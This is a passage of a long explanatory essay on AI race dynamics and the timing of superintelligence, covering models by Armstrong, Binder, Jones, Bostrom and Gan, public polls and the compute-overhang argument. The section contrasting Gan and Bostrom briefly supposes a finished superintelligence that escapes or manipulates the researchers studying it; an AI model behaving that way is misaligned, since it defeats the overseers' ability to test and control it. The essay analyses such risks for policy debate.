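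A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth *se* more to it than a competitor's. In return, it adds ε to the danger in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

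*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Enmity lowers *s* because it makes winning more valuable. Extra teams lower it because a team's own recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and in a crowded field it probably won't.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable one always wins, but a close competitor can force it to take risks. Let Δ be its advantage over the runner-up. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and would then get a payoff of about *s* − Δ. By letting the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay if

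*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), that is, if *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, its advantage divided by the level of enmity, or at 1 if its advantage is large enough. With full enmity and an advantage of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. When capabilities are secret, no team can adjust its safety in response to a close competitor.

In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risk. The table shows the chance of disaster the formulas give when μ = 2.

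| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

There are exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything about one another can be safer than teams that know only about themselves. For two teams with both μ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if they know everything about one another and 78 percent if they know only about themselves.

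Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams build trust, agree on shared aims and, above all, merge. The founders instead formed competing teams. OpenAI began as a second team to oppose DeepMind, and people who had helped to found or run OpenAI later started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The companies also know a good deal about one another, because they publish test scores and hire one another's staff.

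Two of the model's simplifications matter for judging founders. Every team has the same values, so none enters the race in order to be more careful than the rest. And precautions always slow a team down, whereas Amodei claims that some attract good researchers and customers, which would make a careful company more capable. The model also leaves out when superintelligence arrives. The danger it describes comes from carelessness, and any harm from having less time to prepare would be in addition to that.

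### When an entrant breaks even

An invented example shows how the benefits and harms might compare. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first will run a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A careful new company has a 25 percent chance of being that decisive developer, and would cut the risk to 15 percent if it were. Its entry then lowers the total risk by

0.25 × 5 = 1.25 percentage points.

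But the company also brings superintelligence forward by three months. If safety work would have cut the risk by a fifth each year, a year's work is worth about 4 points, so losing a quarter of a year costs

20 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1 point.

On these figures, the company should enter, but its entry makes the world only a quarter of a point safer. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain from entry | Loss from haste | Total risk |
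|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.00 | falls by 0.25 |
| It brings superintelligence forward by four months | 1.25 | 1.33 | rises by 0.08 |
| Its chance of being decisive is 18 percent | 0.90 | 1.00 | rises by 0.10 |
| It cuts the risk only to 17 percent | 0.75 | 1.00 | rises by 0.25 |
| Safety work cuts the risk by 30 percent a year | 1.25 | 1.50 | rises by 0.25 |
| Competitors copy it, and their risk falls to 19 percent | 2.00 | 1.00 | falls by 1.00 |
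| Competitors hurry to beat it, and their risk rises to 21 percent | 0.50 | 1.00 | rises by 0.50 |

The last two rows correspond to the race to the top and the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Somebody else is decisive in three cases out of four, so a one-point change in competitors' risk matters more than a two-point change in the entrant's own. Amodei's case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on whether other companies copy its precautions.

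### How large the effects really are

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but there is some evidence about each. A 25 percent chance of being decisive would be plausible for Anthropic in 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls it the company currently winning the race. Its founders could hardly have claimed such odds in 2021, when they had no product. There may also be no decisive developer. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile commentary on an essay by Amodei, reports him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If several developers build superintelligence within months of one another, the most careful one can make only its own system safer, unless that system can protect people from the others.

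The same narrow gaps limit how much any one company's own research speeds things up. If the leader vanished, the runner-up would probably reach the same point a few months later. But a company also affects the date by frightening its competitors and persuading investors. Hao (2025) reports in *Empire of AI* that while Amodei was at OpenAI, he argued for enlarging its language models as fast as possible, without releasing them immediately, to extend its lead. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of the best available chips when a few dozen counted as large-scale. DeepMind put more resources into language models after seeing the result, but the leaders of Google and Meta did not commit fully until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hao concludes that no other company would have spent so much so early. If she is right, OpenAI's founders and the future founders of Anthropic may together have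 brought today's systems forward by more than the three months in the example, though Google already had capable chatbots that it had chosen not to release.

ChatGPT's release also shows how a company can hasten a race while trying not to. Amodei says Anthropic held back its first Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". According to *The Atlantic*, OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. They were reacting to their beliefs about a competitor, much as the teams do in the model.

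The hardest quantity to estimate is how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be. Amodei has described the years since he left OpenAI as almost "a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. It is a poor experiment because the companies copy one another and because OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded people when Anthropic's founders left. If their departure made OpenAI less careful, that counts against founding Anthropic. And the more the race to the top succeeds, the more alike the two companies will become, so a small difference between them could mean that Anthropic has achieved either little or a great deal.

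Founders who make these estimates usually stand to gain from the answer. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak complains that the statement never discusses the enormous incentives the company's founders, funders and staff would have to accelerate. Those incentives have grown since. On 19 November 2026 Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq exchange ahead of the company's expected stock-market listing. Eleven days later he published the essay in which he called for legal limits on the most advanced AI but not a ban, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He may be entirely sincere, but the verdict can depend on whether a company's chance of being decisive is 25 percent or 18, and even an honest person with a fortune at stake can get that wrong.

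## Calculating when to go ahead (from 2020)

Whether a careful newcomer makes the world safer depends partly on the value of a few months' delay. Since 2020, several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate that value and the best time to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Their proposed launch times range from immediately to several decades from now, and they disagree more about which losses to count than about the technology.

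### The point where waiting stops paying

Damon Binder published the simplest of these models in 2021. Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would cause a catastrophe with probability *P*, and that safety research lowers *P* at a rate of *k* a year. Meanwhile there is a background hazard, *m*, the yearly chance that something else ends the story first. The chance of lasting until year *t* and then launching successfully is

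*W*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*).

Its rate of change is e^(−*mt*) × [*kP* − *m*(1 − *P*)]. The first term in the brackets is what a little more waiting gains, because the launch becomes safer. The second is what it costs, because a launch that would have succeeded may now come too late. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal:

*kP* = *m*(1 − *P*), which gives *P* = *m*/(*m* + *k*).

Let *P* start at 50 percent and *k* be 20 percent a year. The value of *m* depends on whose survival matters. On the person-affecting view, *m* is the chance that an average living person dies in a given year, which is about 2.5 percent for someone with 40 years left. The best time to go ahead is then after about 7.5 years, when the risk has fallen to 11 percent. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths do not count against waiting, so *m* is only the chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1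 percent a year, the best time is after about 23 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.5 percent.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that a person now alive sees it succeed | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 7.5 years | 11% | 74% | 88% |
| After 23 years | 0.5% | 56% | 97% |

Both columns use the same forecasts, but their launch dates are more than fifteen years apart. The formula also determines how much another year of waiting must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. When the risk is 20 percent, the year must reduce it by about 2 percentage points to benefit the average living person, but by only 0.08 points to benefit humanity.

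Even 0.1 percent a year may be too high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which forecasters with excellent records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and experts put it at 6 percent. Spread evenly, those figures come to between 0.01 and 0.08 percent a year, even with the risk from AI included. At those rates, the launch in the example would be postponed to between 24 and 33 years from now. However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that people who wait for superintelligence may have to get through other dangerous inventions without its help, which a constant *m* doesn't take into account.

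Binder saw that the formula has an awkward consequence when the people deciding care mainly about themselves. Suppose safety improves by 10 percent a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies would go ahead when the risk is 9 percent. If researchers then published a technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8, they would make that government's launch safer but also earlier, and the risk might have been far lower at the later date.

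### Growing out of danger

Binder treated the background hazard as fixed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a student at Columbia University, had asked whether economic growth changes it. Slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner from January 2025 start from a claim by several philosophers and scientists that humanity is in a "time of perils", which it will either survive for good or not survive at all. In this period, humanity can already build weapons that might destroy it but does not yet spend much on protection. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, which became a working paper in 2020, examines how the danger changes as the economy expands. If the danger rises only moderately with the size of the economy, a richer society can afford enough safety to reduce it again, but if the danger rises very rapidly, no amount of spending can keep up with it.

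The Oxford economist Philip Trammell later joined the project. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons why faster growth can make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. First, people spend less time at each level of technology. If a level carries a risk of 0.2 percent a year and it takes fifty years to invent a way out, the total risk is 9.5 percent. If everything goes twice as fast, people are exposed for twenty-five years and the total risk is 4.9 percent. Second, richer people will give up more consumption for safety, so risk first rises with wealth and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

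Going faster doesn't change the total risk when the danger lies in the steps themselves. If humanity must run five experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is 9.6 percent whether they take ten years or fifty. The paper concedes this in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), and adds that faster growth raises the risk if the danger increases more than in proportion to the pace. For example, if running experiments twice as fast makes each month four times as dangerous, finishing in half the time still doubles the total danger.

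Building the first superintelligence looks much more like one of these experiments than like living among dangerous weapons for fifty years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result is also about speeding up all technology equally, whereas an engineer who joins an AI company speeds up AI and leaves vaccines and arms control roughly where they were, at least until the AI can help with them. Even if the danger eventually falls, it may fall too late. In a forum discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why so many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people usually discuss the risk from AI over the next 20 to 100.

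### How much risk wealth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept from AI if it would otherwise make everyone much richer. He finds that the answer depends above all on how quickly extra wealth loses value to people as they get richer.

Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, which they call log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and total well-being has an upper limit.

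In the version of the model that Stanford GSB, the university's business school, describes, AI brings very fast growth and a 1 percent chance each year of ending the world. Suppose that incomes grow by 10 percent a year, that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and that they can switch the AI off after *T* years and keep what they have gained. With log utility they should choose the *T* that maximises

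e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*),

the chance of survival times the well-being of the survivors. The maximum is at *T* = 100 − 60 = 40 years. The table gives the same calculation for larger values of γ.

| γ | Years with the AI running | Growth in income | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

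The top row matches Jones's own result. He reports that with log utility the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, but that the acceptable risk is much lower once γ reaches 2. He also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the start or raises growth to 10 percent a year. The acceptable risk in that case is again 33 percent with log utility, and 2 percent or less when γ is 2 or 3.

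Jones finds that people with bounded utility stay cautious even if AI could bring a singularity, which he models as infinite growth in a finite time. In the example with γ at 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven risk for unlimited wealth. Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* says that if utility has no ceiling, as with log utility, people offered infinite wealth should accept any risk short of certain death. Most people would surely take that as evidence against log utility. Another forum post, *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, puts empirical estimates of γ at around 1.5. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which risk rises with consumption. When γ is above 1, its planner tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

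Calculations like these are easy to get wrong. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the post's results on when to pause AI. The corrected results show that a pause is best in some cases where the original results did not.

Wealth alone is therefore a weak reason to risk extinction. Jones remarks that people need more years of life, not a fourth television. He finds that people should accept much more risk if AI could help them live longer.

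### The surgery analogy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life. In 2003 he had argued that safety was worth millions of years of delay, but here he takes the person-affecting view and asks what would be best for people already alive. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a roulette player who refuses to play is safe. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

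His first calculation compares launching at once with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people of every age died only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

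The more useful calculation allows for waiting. Bostrom gives people a yearly risk of death of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and lets safety work lower the launch risk at a rate *r*. The best moment is when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

This is close to Binder's formula, and the two would be identical if a successful launch abolished death. The table gives the best delay in years for different starting risks and yearly reductions in that risk.

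| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 0.6 |
| 20% | none | none | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | none | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

Most of the delays are under ten years. An early launch makes sense both when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The delays can look more cautious than they are. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year, people wait almost nine years and then launch with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone.

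Bostrom then adds complications, which change the answer considerably in the same case. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the distant centuries lose most of their value, and by his formulas the best time to launch is after 15 years, at a 23 percent risk of extinction. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the delay drops to under 6 years and the risk rises to 37 percent. Few of these changes produce very long delays, and Bostrom considers his result robust, but it is not very robust as a guide to how much risk of extinction to accept.

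He also allows for people valuing an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He represents this with a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics. A curvature of 0 would mean that every extra year counts equally. At 0.26, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, and the threshold for launching at once, leaving discounting aside, falls only from 97 to 93 percent. If people thought the longer life only twice as good, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. Health economists have asked patients about only a few extra years, so nobody knows whether their figure applies to a thousand extra years.

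### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, safety improves at the same rate whether or not a superintelligence exists to be studied. Bostrom thinks this is wrong, because safety researchers can work only on a system's predecessors until it is built. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for its weaknesses and use it to help with their work. He expects safety to improve very fast for some weeks or months and fast for around a year, with diminishing returns after that. Legg made a similar point in 2008.

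The most valuable time to pause is therefore after building the system and before deploying it widely. Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios it is better to build the system sooner, and in many the best pause lasts months or a few years.

An invented example shows this plan's appeal and its weakness. Suppose that each year of safety work before the system exists cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, and that the first year of work on the finished system halves it. A developer that takes three more years to finish the system and then launches immediately leaves 73 percent of the original risk. One that finishes now and pauses for a year before launching leaves 50 percent, and launches two years earlier. But if competitors make the pause impossible, the developer that hurried launches with all of the original risk. And if developers would have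 paused in either case, hurrying loses three years of safety work, and only the lives saved by an earlier launch can make up for that.

Tests during the pause would help. Bostrom models tests that dangerous systems usually fail and fairly safe ones usually pass, though the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He observes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

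Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, since most people now alive could still expect to see the launch. If near-superintelligent systems spread biological weapons or provoked wars, that would be a reason to launch sooner.

All this assumes that somebody can choose the date. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger also depends on market structure, on limited resources and on the institutions that shape how developers trade speed against safety. Bostrom accepts that nobody controls the timing, and lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

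- It could come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If nobody heeds the warnings and no disaster follows, the people who gave them lose credibility.
- It could produce rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger.
- Development could continue in secret, in less cooperative countries or under a military exemption. Governments that noticed AI's strategic importance might compete harder, and signatories to a treaty might cheat or accuse one another of cheating.
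- It could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another, or radicalise some of the campaigners. AI companies might close ranks and shut out researchers who worry about safety.
- It could leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI would have reduced, and build up an overhang of chips and algorithms.
- Enforcing it could require a machinery of control that lasts, and a short pause could harden into a permanent ban.

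Bostrom calls these outcomes quite plausible but does not estimate their likelihood. Several, such as military secrecy and fiercer competition between countries, could just as easily result from a race. Most are objections to a bad pause and would be reasons to design a better one. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But by his account, any such lead is only a few months.

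### When the danger comes before the launch

Bostrom's plan requires that a finished system be safe to keep while researchers study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops that assumption. It models the period in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outdoing the best human experts at virtually everything. Running a powerful AI is dangerous, as is each advance to a stronger one, and safety research reduces both risks. The main numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in permanent loss of human control.

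A pause adds knowledge that protects everything still to come, but leaves people exposed to the current model while it lasts. If a month's research removes a fraction *s* of all later hazard, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* the monthly hazard of standing still, a month's pause reduces the total by about

*sA* − *w*.

At the start, *s* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month of pausing is worth 0.117. By month 16 the value of another month is negative, because the model has become dangerous to keep running and little danger remains that new knowledge could prevent.

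This points to an earlier pause than Bostrom's. Gan also tests Bostrom's reason for pausing late by letting the productivity of safety research triple as models improve. In a further variant, half the knowledge from early research is useless by the end, because methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. The table shows the best time to begin a twelve-month pause in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research.

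| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to begin | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 27% |

Waiting is much better only when both changes apply, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. Losing knowledge does more harm than choosing the wrong month, and it weakens any case for an early pause, including the one in Gan's main scenario, where knowledge keeps its full value.

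Gan and Bostrom could both be right about different systems. If developers can lock a finished superintelligence away and study it safely, they should pause late. If it can escape or manipulate them while they study it, they will face most of the danger before they decide whether to launch. Gan's scenario assumes that danger rises steeply, with three quarters of it in the last three months. The 75 percent figure is far above the 5 to 10 percent that Gan cites as the median in surveys of AI researchers.

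Slowing down does not by itself reduce risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan says that whether slower progress does more good than harm depends on facts about hazards and safety research, "not about preferences". That is true when avoiding catastrophe is the only aim, and it is why Gan, unlike Bostrom, doesn't have to decide whose lives count.

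Those facts limit what a government can promise. Suppose it wants to cap the risk at about 5 percent a month for all companies together and delay no milestone by more than a year. Without any safety work, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve its hazard almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in Gan's scenario, so the work would take 17 of the 30 months available. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both limits.

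### Future generations and the patient's consent

Bostrom's paper dismayed some of his admirers, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the paper reckless because it leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom did so much to establish. Bostrom states this limit plainly and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Häggström calls this disclaimer a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom answer critics by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

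In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view is not his all-things-considered view. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views. He also thinks philosophers should work out what each view implies, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to treating all possible future people equally.

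Even a little concern for future people changes the result a great deal. In the earlier case, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a twentieth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later, under Bostrom's formula they could wait about 22 years instead of 9, which would halve the risk of extinction from 32 percent to 16. Many parents would probably accept that exchange for their own children. Bostrom expects such feelings roughly to cancel out, since people also love their elderly parents. That may be true for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue, which has no counterpart in favor of going ahead sooner.

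Another reader of the paper noticed that the model gives the same result for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 percent of people. Almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill most of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, yet that would be better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could carry on. Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. That distinction might excuse a government that decides not to interfere, but it is a weaker excuse for the people building the system, because they are doing more than allowing it.

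Other readers objected that there are more possible outcomes than a long life or death. The people who control a superintelligence might keep its benefits for themselves or use it to oppress everyone else, and medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom said that medical progress against ageing had been slow so far.

The surgery analogy raises the question of consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people, whose interests differ. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, then by Bostrom's formula a person with ten years left does best with a launch in about two years, at a risk of 31 percent. A person with sixty years left does best to wait nine years, until the risk is below 7 percent. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for haste, since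 the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. He rejects the opposing argument, that people who reach seventy have had a full life and the young should take priority, because old age would be very different if people stayed healthy.

Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. A delay also binds people who have not consented to it, and dying patients who would gladly take the chance have a real grievance. But a delay leaves them with the illness they already have, whereas a failed launch kills healthy people who wanted no part in it. People ordinarily demand a much stronger justification for killing the healthy than for leaving the sick to die, even when the numbers are equal.

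### How fast people want AI to go

No country has held a vote of the kind Häggström wants, but pollsters have asked people how fast AI should be developed. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked 3,128 adults in the United States whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed, though the question did not mention extinction or cures.

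Two groups that campaign for stricter AI rules have asked more pointed questions. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute found that 72 percent of 1,001 American voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, and 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. Both groups chose their own wording, but Gallup's result is consistent with theirs. All three polls covered only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the people Häggström would consult.

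Researchers are much more divided. In late 2023 AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 5 percent chose much slower, 30 percent somewhat slower, 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent somewhat faster and 16 percent much faster. The assumption of an equal change removes the worry that careful developers would slow down while careless ones did not. People who work in the field may also be unusually hopeful about it, and they answered before the systems of the past three years existed.

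None of these surveys asked how much risk people would accept in return for a much longer life. Häggström is sure that most would think the question mad. The closest evidence is a 2013 Pew Research Center poll of 2,012 American adults. In that poll, 56 percent said they would not want medical treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond, and 38 percent said they would. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, and survivors who were asked again a year later would give up even less.

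## Whether moving sooner makes the transition gentler (from 2023)

Bostrom's plan rests on the idea that safety work is most valuable in the months around the arrival of superintelligence. Altman (2023) had already argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that developers could have more of those months if they started sooner. OpenAI published the piece on 24 February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT.

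In Altman's argument, timelines are how long the world waits for AGI, and takeoff is how fast AGI then leads to much more powerful successors. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay, quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". A long wait followed by a slow takeoff would give people even more time, so the argument works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Altman thought it did, because unused computing power would build up in the meantime. He also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon. During a slow takeoff, researchers could learn about safety by experiment and society could adapt. Even so, he expected the final stages to go quickly and thought developers might have to slow down together at critical moments.

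He proposed giving up time before AGI to gain time after it. Suppose moving sooner leaves six years of preparation and then an eighteen-month takeoff, while waiting leaves ten years and then a six-month takeoff. Moving sooner loses four years of preparation and adds one year of takeoff, so it is better only if a year during takeoff is worth more than four years beforehand. If there is only an even chance that developers will use the extra year carefully, a carefully used year has to be worth more than eight.

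The blogger Scott Alexander thought moving sooner took too much time away from alignment research. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had brought their date for superintelligence forward from 2043 to 2031 within about a year. He suspected them of overreacting, but on their figures alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. He also doubted that OpenAI had gained anything in return. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's, so its research had only "moved everyone forward together". OpenAI's plan also required companies that had hurried for years to start behaving responsibly just when their products were most lucrative.

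### What piles up during a pause

An overhang can consist of unused methods as well as unused chips. Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, and companies buy them to run existing models. Researchers keep looking for methods that get the same result with less computation, and test them on small models. When the governments lift the limit, a developer can use all the new chips and methods in its first large run.

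If methods improve threefold a year, the same chips can do nine times as much after two years. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), adds the effect of better hardware. The computation that a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow only about 1.7-fold in two years, but 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one.

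Companies may also keep buying more chips, perhaps fast enough to sustain the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training computation. The table shows how far a developer could jump after a two-year pause under different assumptions.

| During the pause | Gain from methods | Gain from chips | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods improve threefold a year, and nobody adds or replaces chips | 9 | 1 | 9-fold |
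| Methods improve threefold a year, and the same budget buys better chips | 9 | 1.7 | 16-fold |
| Methods improve threefold a year, and companies expand their computing power 4.5-fold a year | 9 | 20 | 182-fold |
| Methods improve 1.5-fold a year, and the same budget buys better chips | 2.3 | 1.7 | 4-fold |

Without the pause, developers would have made the whole 182-fold increase over the same two years, in smaller steps. On these assumptions, developers never end up further ahead after the jump than they would have been without the pause, and in three of the four rows they end up far behind. A pause can therefore make progress more abrupt while still delaying it. The abruptness matters most if the dangerous level of capability falls within the jump, because nobody then gets to study a system just below that level.

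Governments could also raise the limit gradually. Belrose accepts that this would help but doubts they would do it carefully, and she points out that the computing power available for training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over two years, that range gives a gain of between 3-fold and 28-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the gain also depends on the size of the model. The earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach's team could account for less than 100-fold in small models, or about 1.5-fold a year. They attributed most of the rest to the transformer, whose advantage over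 older designs grows with the amount of computation.

Researchers who can train only small models might overlook a method of that kind, and then no overhang would form. Or they might find it without realising its value, and discover its full effect only in the first large run after the pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some support to the first, more reassuring possibility. He writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in methods "tends to correlate with access to compute", and he regards most new methods as discoveries made along the way to larger systems.

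However, AI is doing a growing part of the research, which could speed up progress. If methods alone sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a threefold yearly improvement would become eightfold, or anything from about threefold to 24-fold across METR's range. If a ban on large training runs left existing models free to do research, an overhang could therefore build up much faster now than in 2023. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would prevent much of this buildup, because it restricts research and tracks chips as well as limiting training.

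### Whether haste uses up the chips

One reader in the discussion of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* thought Altman had the overhang backwards. In 2023 companies could still have spent far more on computing power than they did, so the makers of an AGI built then could soon have given it many times more chips. Another reader replied that Altman must have been thinking of the price of chips, since after ten years' delay an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both effects are real, so moving sooner reduces the overhang from cheaper chips but leaves more room for a sudden increase in spending.

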